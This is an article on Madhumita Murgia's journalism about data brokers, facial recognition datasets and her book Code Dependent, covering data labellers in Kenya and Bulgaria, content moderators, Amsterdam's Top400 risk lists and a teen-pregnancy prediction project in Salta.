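# Madhumita Murgia's reporting on AI's human costs and "Code Dependent"

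## From data brokers to facial recognition: Murgia's reporting before 2023

Madhumita Murgia is a British and Indian journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the Financial Times (FT). She became the paper's first AI editor in 2023. A year later she published *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI*, a book about people who label data for AI systems, are scrutinized by them or use them at work. For about a decade before that she had mostly reported on technology and the trade in personal data, and she began covering AI largely by asking where its data came from.

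Murgia studied biology and clinical immunology at Oxford and then worked on HIV vaccines, according to The Week's *'Code Dependent': Madhumita Murgia reveals how AI is targeting the marginalised*. Her literary agency, PEW Literary, says she also has a master's degree in science journalism from New York University. She joined Wired UK in 2012, later became technology editor of The Telegraph, and moved in 2016 to the FT, where she was European technology correspondent.

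### Her own data profile

In 2014, advertisements were following Murgia from one website to the next. She later told Publishers Weekly that she wondered what the profiles behind these advertisements looked like, who was collecting them and how accurate they were. She tried to answer these questions in *My Identity For Sale*, which she wrote for Wired under her earlier surname, Venkataramanan. The article won an award for young science journalists the following year.

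The trade starts with cookies, small pieces of code or text that websites leave in visitors' browsers. A company that has arrangements with many websites can recognise its own cookie on each of them, and so record which of them that browser has visited. Data brokers gather these records, combine them with others (the electoral register, house prices, card purchases, phone locations) and sell the result.

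To see her own record, Murgia went to Eyeota, a profiling firm with offices in Singapore, Berlin and Sydney. Eyeota placed a cookie in her browser when she visited its partner sites, and could attach up to a thousand attributes to it. The firm did not have her name, but it had worked out from her browsing that she was a woman aged 26 to 35 in the media or internet industry, that she liked films and start-ups, and that she planned to buy flights within 14 days.

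Eyeota also bought data from the credit-rating agency Experian, whose Mosaic database sorts the British population by postcode into 15 groups and 66 lifestyle types. The profile of Murgia's type ran to 16 pages. It covered her ethnicity, education and finances, and predicted that she took taxis home late at night, avoided DIY shops and had met most of her friends at university. Experian would not tell her all of Mosaic's sources, and gave only voter registration and census records as examples.

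Murgia called the combined portrait precise and accurate. But Mosaic describes a type of person who lives at a type of address, and Experian gives the same description to everyone it puts in that type. Murgia, a young media worker renting a converted flat in south-west London, may simply have fit her type well. One close match can't establish how often such profiles are right, but it does show that a firm could buy and resell a plausible guess about her habits and temperament without knowing her name.

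UK law at the time let companies trade details such as postcode, age and gender without consent, on the ground that these did not identify anyone by themselves. Murgia relied on other people's research to argue that people could be identified without their names. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had found that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out about 87 per cent of Americans. (The Wired article gives "age" instead of date of birth, which would identify far fewer people; Murgia gave the correct details in her 2017 TEDxExeter talk, *How data brokers sold my identity*.) Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had studied 15 months of phone locations from 1.5 million people, with names removed, and found that four places and times were enough to pick out 95 per cent of them.

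### Advertising and medical data

Murgia described the next stage of the trade to Parliament in July 2019, in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *The Right to Privacy (Article 8) and the Digital Revolution* (2019). When someone opens a web page, software sends a description of that person to companies that might want to advertise there. The companies bid automatically, and the winner's advertisement appears within milliseconds. The description can include location, purchases and health interests. Murgia complained that nobody outside the system knew which companies received the description or what they did with it.

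Two executives of Acxiom, a large marketing-data company, sat on the same panel. Alex Hazell, its head of UK legal, asked what harm there was in receiving a more relevant advertisement instead of a random one. Murgia had already partly answered this by citing someone else's investigation, which found that employers including Amazon and Goldman Sachs had shown job advertisements on Facebook only to people below a certain age, so older users might never learn of the vacancies.

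That November the FT tested health websites in two steps, described in the full text that BusinessDay republished. Using open-source tools, the reporters first checked 100 sites and found that 79 per cent placed tracking cookies without the consent that UK law requires. DoubleClick, Google's advertising arm, appeared on 78 per cent of the sites and Amazon on 48 per cent. The reporters then examined what ten sites were sending. Drugs.com sent DoubleClick the names of drugs that users had typed in. WebMD sent Facebook symptoms and diagnoses, including "drug overdose". BabyCentre sent Amazon's marketing arm details of menstrual cycles. Eight of the ten also sent a browser identifier, which might let the recipient link the information to a person.

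The Star (2019) conflated the FT's two steps and reported that 79 sites leaked what users typed, but the FT had checked for this on only ten. The FT's method recorded what left the browser but could not follow the data any further. Google said it had marked the sites as sensitive and kept their data out of personalised advertising. Amazon said it did not use publishers' information to build advertising audiences, but would not confirm what it did with the fertility data. Facebook said the sites had broken its rules and that it was investigating. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), promised to assess the FT's evidence before deciding what to do.

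Medical records had worried Murgia since the Wired article, in which she described a patient record that the company OmegaSolver had displayed on its website. The campaign group MedConfidential had captured the record, which showed that an unnamed woman aged 81 to 85 had made 257 hospital visits. Murgia argued that if the company had also had the woman's postcode, it could easily have matched her to the electoral roll. OmegaSolver declined to comment. The National Health Service (NHS) was then preparing to restart, in about 500 practices, a scheme for sharing family doctors' records called care.data, which it had put on hold. During the pandemic Murgia returned to NHS data and to the health service's dealings with Palantir, a US data-analysis company.

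### Faces as training data

The brokers used people's personal data to sell them things. In 2019 Murgia turned to the use of data to build AI.

Machine learning software finds patterns in examples, called training data, and uses those patterns to make predictions instead of following rules written by hand. To build facial recognition, engineers supply a very large number of photographs, each labeled with the identity of the person in it. The software adjusts itself until it can turn any face into a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person but not for pictures of different people. It can then identify a new face by comparing that face's numbers with those of stored images.

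Facial recognition software trained on posed portraits did badly with faces in shadow or half hidden by a scarf, so researchers wanted natural pictures, which were plentiful on the internet. *Who's using your face?* (Murgia, 2019) begins with Jillian York, an activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. A friend had told her that nearly a dozen images of her, from 2008 to 2015, were in a dataset that a contractor had compiled for a US intelligence research agency. The dataset held 21,294 face images of 3,500 people.

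The friend, Berlin-based researcher Adam Harvey, had done the underlying research. He had collected more than 300 face datasets and identified some 5,000 academic papers that cited them. The FT worked with him to find out what people had built with the faces. It also confirmed the identities of others in York's dataset, including an Al-Jazeera journalist and an Egyptian scientist who had joined the Tahrir Square protests. None of them had known they were in it. Murgia also interviewed people who made such datasets. Terry Boult of the University of Colorado had photographed about 1,700 students with a long-range camera without telling them, because people behave differently when they know about a camera. He said state law did not require their permission as long as he did not know who they were.

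Murgia gave some space to arguments in defence of the datasets. Most of the scraped photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let anyone copy them, though the organisation behind the licences said that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy. Karl Ricanek, who had built two public face datasets at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, was more worried about Google and Facebook than about governments. Some researchers argued that without shared datasets, only companies of that size would have enough faces to work with. That is a serious argument for sharing data among researchers, but it does not explain why nobody had asked the people in the pictures for permission.

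The largest public collection was Microsoft's MS Celeb, released in 2016, which contained about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. According to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a licensed copy of the FT's report, Microsoft had taken the images from the web without consent. Researchers at IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia and Hitachi cited the dataset in papers, as did researchers at SenseTime and Megvii, which supplied equipment to the authorities in Xinjiang. The citations show that the companies' researchers worked with the data, but not which products, if any, resulted.

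"Celeb" was a loose description, since Harvey counted 798 journalists in the dataset, with 69,219 images between them. The FT named four people as examples of the arguably private individuals in it: the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill. Besides the pictures, however, Microsoft had distributed a list of a million names for researchers to gather pictures of. The table on Harvey's page, *Microsoft Celeb*, gives no image count for any of the four, which according to his key means that Microsoft had distributed their names but not their photographs.

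Microsoft took the site down after the FT's reporting. Harvey dates the removal to April or May 2019, while *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) dates it to June. The company said that a former employee had run the site and that "the research challenge is over". Duke University and Stanford also withdrew datasets that Harvey had documented.

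MS Celeb stayed in circulation. By 10 June someone had put it on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, where Harvey counted 44 downloads. That autumn, a competition's organisers at Imperial College London and elsewhere offered entrants a 25-gigabyte version. In November Microsoft's own researchers reported in a paper that they had used the dataset.

Dulhanty and Wong, at the University of Waterloo, used the competition's version to test whether being in the training data makes a person easier to recognise. They took a leading open-source system trained on about 5.2 million of the images and tested it on 1,000 people from the training data and 1,000 others, hiding each person's pictures among more than a million faces of strangers. The system's first guess was right 79.7 per cent of the time for people it had trained on and 75.7 per cent for the rest. The gap was nearly seven points for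 women and only about one for men. Being in the dataset therefore made people easier to recognise, but the 75.7 per cent figure is arguably more troubling. The system usually recognised people it had not trained on, so staying out of the dataset would have protected hardly anyone.

### King's Cross

Live facial recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and checks each face against a watchlist, whereas unlocking a phone compares one face with one stored image, with the owner's cooperation. On 12 August 2019 the FT reported that the private owner of the 67-acre King's Cross estate in London was using it on visitors. The Register's *Plot twist* (2019) quoted the story the same day and noted that the estate included Google's UK headquarters. BBC News' *Data regulator probes King's Cross facial recognition tech* reported that the developer, Argent, confirmed it used the technology to "ensure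 public safety". The ICO opened an inquiry within days.

On 2 September the King's Cross partnership corrected its admission, saying that two cameras had used facial recognition between May 2016 and March 2018 and that it had deleted the data when they stopped. If so, the system had been off for 17 months when the FT's story appeared. Research Live's *Facial recognition tech ‘not currently used’ at King’s Cross* reports the statement, which also said there were no plans to bring the technology back. The partnership had such plans only weeks earlier. City AM's *King’s Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans* describes a letter of 14 August in which it told the mayor of London that it was bringing in an upgraded system to spot "flagged" individuals. The FT's story appeared before that system was in use.

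It also revealed a police connection. The partnership said it had been helping the police, and both forces at first denied knowing about this. The Metropolitan Police then acknowledged giving the estate pictures of seven people under a local agreement, according to Silicon UK's *Met Police ‘Provided Seven Images’ For King’s Cross Face Recognition Scheme*. The force had no record of whether the cameras had ever matched any of the seven. It apologised for misinforming the mayor, and London's police units were told not to make any more such agreements.

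The inquiry ended much more quietly than it began. ICO's *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025), an entry in the regulator's log of information requests, refers to an outcome letter sent to King's Cross in 2019. When asked for a copy, the ICO withheld part of the information. ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021) reports six completed investigations, very probably including the one into King's Cross. All the organisations had stopped using the technology, and the ICO closed the cases with advice and no further action.

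Few of the people in these stories knew that someone was using their data until a researcher or reporter told them. How much could be undone after that depended on how far the data had spread. The single operator at King's Cross could drop a plan and say that the old records were gone. Microsoft could close a website but could not delete the data that people had already downloaded from it. Murgia had run into the same difficulty with her own profile. After the Wired investigation, she asked her council to make her voter record private, registered for services with a false age and asked Facebook for everything it held on her. She gave up after a few weeks because she decided it was pointless.

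## Code Dependent on the workers behind AI systems

Murgia had the idea for *Code Dependent* in about 2020, while on maternity leave. She had been writing about AI for years and felt that reporters, herself included, covered the software and its inventors but rarely the people affected by it. She told Hiten Patel in the July 2024 podcast *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI* that she then found a dozen people in ten countries whose lives AI had already changed.

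Murgia submitted the manuscript two months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to Esquire Singapore's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024). Most of her reporting therefore predates the boom in generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. She covers generative AI mainly in the last chapter, where she talks to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. The ten chapters, with titles such as "Your Body" and "Your Rights", move from individuals and their jobs up to the Chinese state.

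Picador and Henry Holt published *Code Dependent* in 2024, and it was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction. Murgia describes today's AI, by which she mostly means machine learning, as "less autonomous and more an assistive technology" in *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms*, an extract from the book. Her central claim, on page 267, is that the pattern she noticed was the extent of AI's impact on "society's marginalised and excluded groups", which she lists as refugees, migrants, precarious workers, minorities and women. A dozen stories can show how such harm happens but not how common it is.

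### From a road image to a trained system

The book opens in Kenya with data labelling, in which people mark up images, text or sound so that a system can learn from them. Murgia told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*, that she wanted to start at the beginning of the pipeline because many people assume AI teaches itself.

Suppose a carmaker wants software to recognise what is on the road. A camera on a test car films a drive, and the computer receives each frame as a grid of coloured dots, with nothing to indicate which dots are a lorry. The carmaker sends the frames to an outsourcing firm with a list of categories and rules for awkward cases, such as a cyclist half hidden by a van. A worker draws a box around every vehicle and pedestrian in a frame and picks a category for each box. Some clients want exact outlines instead. Boing Boing's *Kenyans from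 "the toughest neighborhood on earth" trace pixels all day* (2018) describes workers in Nairobi tracing signs, cars and license plates to the pixel. Workers also mark things the car should ignore. The Earthbound Report's review of the book (2026) gives the example of a passing cloud, which the car should not brake for.

A more senior worker checks the boxes and sends back frames where any are loose, missing or in the wrong category. The carmaker's engineers then run the approved frames through the software, which at first places its own boxes more or less at random. A training procedure measures how far these are from the worker's boxes and slightly adjusts the software's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many frames, the software's boxes should nearly match the worker's, and the engineers test it on frames it has not trained on. Because the worker's boxes are the only standard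 of correctness in training, the software will learn to leave out cyclists if workers keep leaving them out.

### Sama in Nairobi

Murgia met labellers who worked for Sama, an outsourcing company. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit to give digital work to poor people, and it has since become a business with outside investors. Murgia told Helena Vieira of LSE Business Review that nearly all the workers she met in Nairobi had done manual jobs, such as selling chicken patties on the street. Most came from Kibera, a very large slum. Sama gave them the minimum wage and sick pay. Some could now put their children through school, pay for their parents' healthcare or move to a better home, even if it was still in Kibera.

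But they had little say over the work. Sama set hourly labelling targets and limited breaks. Clients usually insisted on non-disclosure agreements, so many workers could not tell their families, or even a lawyer, whom they were working for. Often the workers themselves did not know this, or what kind of system they were helping to train. But some workers did know. Joan, a former Sama labeller from Kibera who speaks in BehanBox's *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026), applied because her sister, who already worked there, had told her about the self-driving cars.

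Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) provide an independent check in *The poverty of ethical AI*. In April and May 2023 they visited three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama invited them and arranged most of the interviews, but they also found current and former workers without its help.

Muldoon and colleagues confirmed much of what Murgia had heard about the benefits, but they describe much worse conditions. In an interview with Kavitha Iyer (2024), *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour*, Murgia had said of the labellers she met that it was "not that they're being mistreated". Most workers who spoke to Muldoon and colleagues had contracts of one or three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. Workers who missed their targets might stay late or come in on Saturday, unpaid.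 Some interviewees described managers who benched pregnant women to avoid paying maternity leave, or who offered women jobs in exchange for sex.

Between August and November 2023, after the researchers shared their findings with it, Sama raised base pay to its own estimate of a living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and stopped using screen-monitoring software. Its score on the researchers' ten-point scale of fair work rose from zero to five.

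### Refugees in Bulgaria

In Sofia, Murgia interviewed people who labelled images from home for Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise that mostly employs refugees from the Middle East. She found the arrangement "very uplifting" because it put little pressure on workers to meet targets and let women fit the job around their families. Sara Faizi, an Afghan single mother, made the same point in The News International's *Digital lifeline for refugees in Bulgaria*. She had managed operations at a bank branch, but in Bulgaria she could not take any other job because she did not speak the language and had children to look after.

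Hiba, an Iraqi mother of three, labelled images of roads, pedestrians, kitchens and living rooms. The Week, drawing on the book, reports that she earned the equivalent of 60 cents an image and at least four euros an hour. She had trained her family to do the work too, and together they made between $600 and $1,200 a month. They spent about $1,600, so even in the best months labelling left them about $400 short, and they helped to run a beauty salon to make up the difference.

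When a new shift system ruled out the evening hours that suited Hiba, she complained directly to the client and lost access to the platform for a month. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who has studied labellers in Sofia, told Murgia that people who depend so heavily on these jobs "become obedient to whatever the client says".

### What an hour of labelling is worth

Murgia told Hendrix that labellers' income "is still capped at $4 an hour, whatever that is". She has been inconsistent about this figure. She told Vieira that it was about $3 in Nairobi, and told Esquire Singapore that people labelling images for Tesla cars earned $2.50. Four dollars is about the minimum rate at Humans in the Loop, but much too high a figure for Sama.

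One Sama worker in Kenya showed Muldoon and colleagues a payslip for base pay of 23,805 shillings a month, or $173. Employees worked nine hours a day, excluding breaks, five days a week. That is about 195 hours a month, at 89 cents an hour. Sama's own estimate of a living wage in Kenya for 2022 comes to about $1.03 an hour for the same hours. Murgia may have been adjusting for Kenya's lower prices, but she did not say so. If she was using ordinary exchange rates, she overstated the pay and weakened her own case.

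The clearest comparison between a labeller's pay and a client's price comes from Sama's work for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) summarises the figures, which Billy Perrigo reported in TIME. The lowest-paid labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 before tax, so the real gap was smaller than these figures suggest. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, according to the TIME passage in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. These labellers therefore took home about 11 per cent of the price. The rest had to cover tax, supervisors, checkers and offices, as well as any profit.

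Marie Oldfield complained in her review that Murgia calls the wages low without putting them in context. This isn't quite fair to the Bulgarian story, where Murgia reports what Hiba's household spends. Oldfield is partly right about Kenya, because Murgia's hourly figures vary and a dollar rate means little to a reader who doesn't know what other people there earn.

Some of the context supplied by other researchers and reporters favours Sama. In 2018 its workers made $9 a day, when informal work in the area paid about $2. A senior manager told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama paid 10 to 15 per cent above the market rate for outsourcing firms. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial from 2017 to 2020 and found that people who got training and a job at Sama earned 40 per cent more on average than those who did not. That gain is substantial, but far smaller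 than the company's claim that its recruits' earnings rise 3.6 times. Sama's figure compares people's pay before and after they join, so it includes increases that some of them would have found elsewhere.

Some of Sama's base salaries in 2023 were below the company's own living wage, and some workers were borrowing at high interest to get through the month. The wages were therefore low by Sama's own standard, though better than most of the alternatives. This answers the factual part of Oldfield's objection, but most of the answer comes from sources other than Murgia.

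### Data colonialism

Murgia fits these workers into a larger argument about data colonialism, a term from the academics Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. In the *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, they argue that companies now appropriate data from everyday life on a scale comparable to historical colonialism, and that this feeds a new kind of capitalism. Murgia extends the idea to labour, arguing that AI companies take data and cheap work from poorer countries while the wealth goes to richer ones.

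The argument is strongest when made by someone who grants that the workers are better off than before, as a Kenyan lawyer in the book does. The lawyer says that "giving people work is not charity", and thinks an employer can lift people out of poverty and still treat them as "pawns with no agency". Murgia told Iyer that a woman she had met in Kenya compared labellers to factory workers in Southeast Asia, who sew for $2 an hour without knowing that their stitches will end up in a $3,000 Gucci shoe. Secrecy matters because workers who don't know the client or the product can hardly judge what their work is worth to either.

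One objection to the colonial comparison is that this is ordinary outsourcing. Murgia herself calls it "a standard outsourcing model", and labellers sign contracts and can leave. The people in the face datasets had no such choice, so they fit the comparison with colonial seizure better than Sama's staff do. But the freedom to leave gives labellers little leverage when so many others want their jobs. Managers told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama might have 40,000 applicants at any time, with another 1,000 experienced workers on standby. A client can also move its contract to another country to save a little money. This competition explains most of the low pay. Calling the arrangement "colonialism" adds a claim about who gets the wealth and makes the decisions, and the OpenAI contract is at least consistent with that claim.

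### Content moderators

The labellers on that contract had to read descriptions of child sexual abuse, suicide and torture to train a filter for such text. One told TIME that the work was "torture" and that the week's reading had left him disturbed by Friday. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

Content moderators face similar material when they decide whether a post should stay on a social network. Murgia interviewed Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder for the book. Sama handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a former university science teacher whom she calls Wabe. Only a few weeks into the job, he saw his friends' faces in the material he was moderating.

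The legal disputes have continued long after the book's publication. Kamau Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that by August 2026 thirty former moderators were suing Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. One of them accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who would not comply. In November a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) writes in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the legal fight is testing whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed.

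A separate case against Meta, also featured in the book, was due back in Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026. It concerns the effects of Facebook posts on the people they target. The petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Gunmen killed one petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, three weeks after the first post inciting people against him. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

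### Delivery couriers

Couriers and drivers work for an algorithm more directly. Delivery apps use software to decide who gets a job and what it pays, and the companies keep most of the data. Armin Samii, a computer scientist who delivered for Uber Eats in Pittsburgh, found out by accident that the app was paying him for less distance than he had travelled. He could not reach anyone at the company who would look into it, so he built a free tool, UberCheats, that let other couriers check their trips. Many found that the app had underpaid them too. Murgia told Vieira that nobody ever established whether the underpayment was accidental or deliberate.

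Alexandru Iftimie, an Uber driver in London, kept receiving automated fraud warnings that didn't specify what he had allegedly done. He joined a lawsuit, and a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to hand over his personal data, including the information behind the warnings. But as Scroll.in notes in its review, the court did not make Uber explain how its fraud detection works, so other drivers who get these warnings may be no better able to contest them.

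Samii could test the app because he knew how far he had ridden and what he had earned. A labeller who doesn't know the client has no comparable way to check whether the pay is fair.

### Labelling work by 2026

Drawing boxes on pictures is now only part of data work. Companies first train chatbots on huge amounts of unlabelled text, then ask people to write good answers and rank the chatbots' replies. As the chatbots improved, only a lawyer or a doctor could spot some of their mistakes. By 2025 AI companies were hiring such specialists, as well as mathematicians and programmers, at hourly rates many times higher than those of data workers in Nairobi.

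However, education does not guarantee that much pay. Almost everyone Muldoon and colleagues interviewed at Sama's centre in Gulu, Uganda, had a bachelor's degree, and the lowest-paid Ugandan staff earned between $167 and $215 a month.

Many of those who do the older kind of work remain insecure. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi says that her employer, a large American outsourcing firm, repeatedly benched her for months. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) attributes the layoffs to the end of Sama's contract with Meta, which Sama had failed to persuade to stay. Murgia had predicted a different cause of job losses in the book, where she wrote that labellers would eventually be replaced by the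 systems they were training.

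## Code Dependent on people judged, watched and treated by algorithms

Labellers and couriers apply for their jobs, but much of the rest of *Code Dependent* is about people who never agreed to deal with an algorithm. Murgia often tells the story of Diana Sardjoe, a single mother in Amsterdam, and her family. In the summer of 2016, Sardjoe learned from a letter sent by the mayor's office that one of her sons was on a list of violent young offenders and another was on a list of teenagers who might become criminals, according to NZ Herald's review of the book.

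The second list came partly from risk scoring, which means using data about a person to predict an outcome, such as a crime, and acting on the prediction. Dutch documents show that officials chose many of the names by other means, although Murgia has described the list in interviews as the work of an algorithm.

### How a boy got onto the Top400

Amsterdam created the first list, the Top600, in 2011 after a string of violent robberies. It listed people with a record of "high-impact" crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. The city's governing parties later wanted to expand it to 1,000 names, but officials reported that there were too few such offenders. The city instead started the Top400, for people aged 12 to 23 who seemed likely to go on to serious crime. The researcher Fieke Jansen reconstructed this history from more than 4,000 pages of official documents for *Top400* (2022),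 a report for PILP, a Dutch public-interest litigation group.

Each person on the Top400 got a "director", who coordinated the police, schools and care services for at least two years. Directors could arrange help with debts or schooling, and could also ask street coaches to watch someone and report back. Care services also screened younger siblings.

Young people were usually placed on the Top400 list because they met fixed criteria. Mayor Femke Halsema set these out for councillors in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022). A young person needed at least two arrests, one for a high-impact crime, and three warning signs such as truancy or domestic violence at home. Halsema wrote that this had always been the rule, but in 2021 PILP found a looser route on the city's website, under which one arrest and some other contact with the police could be enough.

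In July 2016 the city also tried ProKid+, a risk score that the police developed. The software used police records of incidents in which a child had been a suspect, incidents at the child's address, and the people the child had allegedly offended with. It weighted these to estimate how likely someone aged 12 to 18 was to commit at least one robbery. Developers built the ProKid scores from police records of 31,769 children, according to *Automating Injustice* (2021) by the campaign group Fair Trials. Fair Trials points out that such a score really predicts whether a child will turn up in police records in connection with a crime. Two boys who behave the same way can therefore get different scores if officers patrol one boy's street more heavily.

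The trial added 125 young people to the Top400. The city says that each had been a suspect at least once and that staff checked every name by hand. The list never reached 400. One document in PILP's collection gives an intake of 213, and another a total of 222 in 2019. If all 125 were among the 213, ProKid+ had supplied nearly three-fifths of the names at that point. But the city ran the score only once and went on adding people by the fixed criteria, and by November 2022 nobody ProKid+ had selected was still listed. Hofstra and Buysse (2023), in *In gesprek met*, count 2,386 people on the two programmes between their start and 2021, so the 125 were about 5 per cent of that total.

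The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom gives a different account in *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026), which says the city used an algorithm "for two years" to select young people. The group may have confused this with the two years that each of them had to stay on the programme.

Whether ProKid+ was AI depends partly on the definition. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Leijten, Kwint en Van Nispen* (2022), a set of answers to parliament, the Dutch justice minister said it was not AI, because the algorithm did not keep learning by itself. But a machine learning system doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. If the developers derived the weights from children's records, Murgia can reasonably call ProKid+ machine learning. That term doesn't fit the rest of the list, which analysts compiled by checking names against criteria.

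### Diana Sardjoe's sons

In a podcast recorded with Patel in July 2024, Murgia said that both of Sardjoe's children were on a list "generated by an algorithm". That is wrong about at least one of them, Damien, who was on the Top600, a list the city filled by counting arrests and convictions. Neslen (2021), in *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears*, reports that he was listed at 14 and that police had arrested him for two street robberies. His older brother was on the Top400. The date of the letter fits the ProKid+ trial, so the city may well have used the score to pick him, but the date alone doesn't prove it.

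Diana Sardjoe told Fair Trials that after that, detectives came to the flat "all the time". When someone tracked stolen property to their apartment block, police took away two of her sons and later released both. She sometimes had to collect a son from the police late at night. Damien told Neslen that officers kept stopping him in the street for his ID, and that he began to think he "might as well do criminal stuff" since they already took him for a criminal. He said his brother had never committed a crime before being listed but later got involved in stealing scooters. By 2021, Damien had been off the list for three years and was a youth worker. Their mother founded an organisation for families in the same position. IDFA's *Mothers* (2022) describes Nirit Peled's documentary, which is made up of four other such accounts.

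Families had little chance to object. An internal briefing told staff who spoke to the parents of ProKid+ children not to name the system or mention the likelihood of an offence. Halsema maintained that the city had explained the reasons in letters and meetings. Nobody could appeal against a listing because it was not a formal decision under Dutch law. People could ask the city to erase their data and object if it refused, but by December 2022 no such objection had succeeded.

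Murgia told Patel that most of the boys came from North African immigrant communities. PILP found no data on the ethnicity of people on the Top400, but its map shows that they lived disproportionately in low-income and migrant neighbourhoods. Documents about the Top600 mention that there were too many "Moroccan" and "Surinamese" juvenile suspects relative to their share of the population. ProKid+ did not use ethnicity or postcode, but leaving them out would not have removed the effects of uneven policing. The evidence makes Murgia's general point about immigrant families plausible, but it does not establish that most of the boys were North African.

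It is harder to show that the lists caused crime. According to ThePrint's *Neither artificial, nor intelligent*, a report of a talk by Murgia in Delhi, she found that ProKid led children to commit more crime. The closest thing to a test is a justice ministry study of the Top600. People on that list reoffended slightly more than a comparison group, according to DutchNews' *Amsterdam Top 600 youth crime prevention project flops* (2023), but the researchers warned that this may only be because police were watching them and so caught them more often. The study did not cover the Top400. Hofstra and Buysse, working for the programme itself, interviewed 14 people from the two lists, most of them relatively cooperative. The interviewees valued having someone who could sort out debts quickly, but also described stigma and police stops they considered unjustified.

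Fair Trials reports that over a third of 2,444 ProKid assessments were wrong, but the assessments came from ProKid 12-, a tool for younger children. The minister says Amsterdam never used that tool for the Top400.

The city gave up ProKid+ because families found its weighting hard to follow. Years later, Bits of Freedom and its allies threatened to sue. Officials agreed to end covert observation by street coaches and to limit what schools passed on, but Halsema refused a settlement that would have acknowledged wrongdoing. The groups dropped the lawsuit, partly because the city had used the algorithm only briefly. NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reports that the city would also stop targeting younger siblings because of the stigma. The Top400 continues as "Safe Alternative". *Person-centred approach*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm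 Register, describes analysts counting arrests and warning signs, much as before.

Being on a list brought a boy police attention, however his name had got there. Abolishing the score therefore removed one way of choosing boys for a list, but most of what Sardjoe complained of continued.

### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

The provincial government of Salta, in northern Argentina, worked with Microsoft on a system to predict teenage pregnancy from surveys of poor neighbourhoods. In 2018 Governor Juan Manuel Urtubey said on television that the system could identify by name, five or six years ahead, a girl who was 86 per cent "predestined" to become pregnant.

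The applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the method that year, in *Sobre la predicción automática de embarazos adolescentes*. The developers had tested the system on data that included near-copies of records it had trained on. It could score well by matching girls already in its training data, so the result did not show how well it would work for new ones. Families also tend to conceal teenage pregnancies, so the survey answers were unreliable. Because the survey recorded pregnancies up to the day of the interview, it could not support a forecast for five years later.

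Urtubey left office in 2019. *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That 'Predicted' Teen Pregnancy*, a Wired investigation by Jemio, Hagerty and Aranda (2022), found that the authorities had not formally assessed the project's effects on girls. Murgia told Hendrix that such projects fail because their makers expect a computer to settle "very messy human scenarios". In Salta, the governor had also advertised an accuracy that nobody had properly measured.

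### Deepfakes and surveillance

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Murgia's chapter on sexual deepfakes features Helen Mort, a British poet, who learned in 2020 that someone had taken ordinary photographs from her social media and turned them into violent pornography. The police told her that whoever did it had committed no crime. Noelle Martin, an Australian, had found doctored pictures of herself on pornographic sites when she was 18. She campaigned for a change in the law, and in 2017 New South Wales made it a crime to distribute altered intimate images without consent.

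Mort would have more help from the law today. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent has been an offence under the Online Safety Act since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to, with effect from early 2026. The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which generate naked pictures of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Even with these laws, a victim still has to find out who made an image and get every copy removed.

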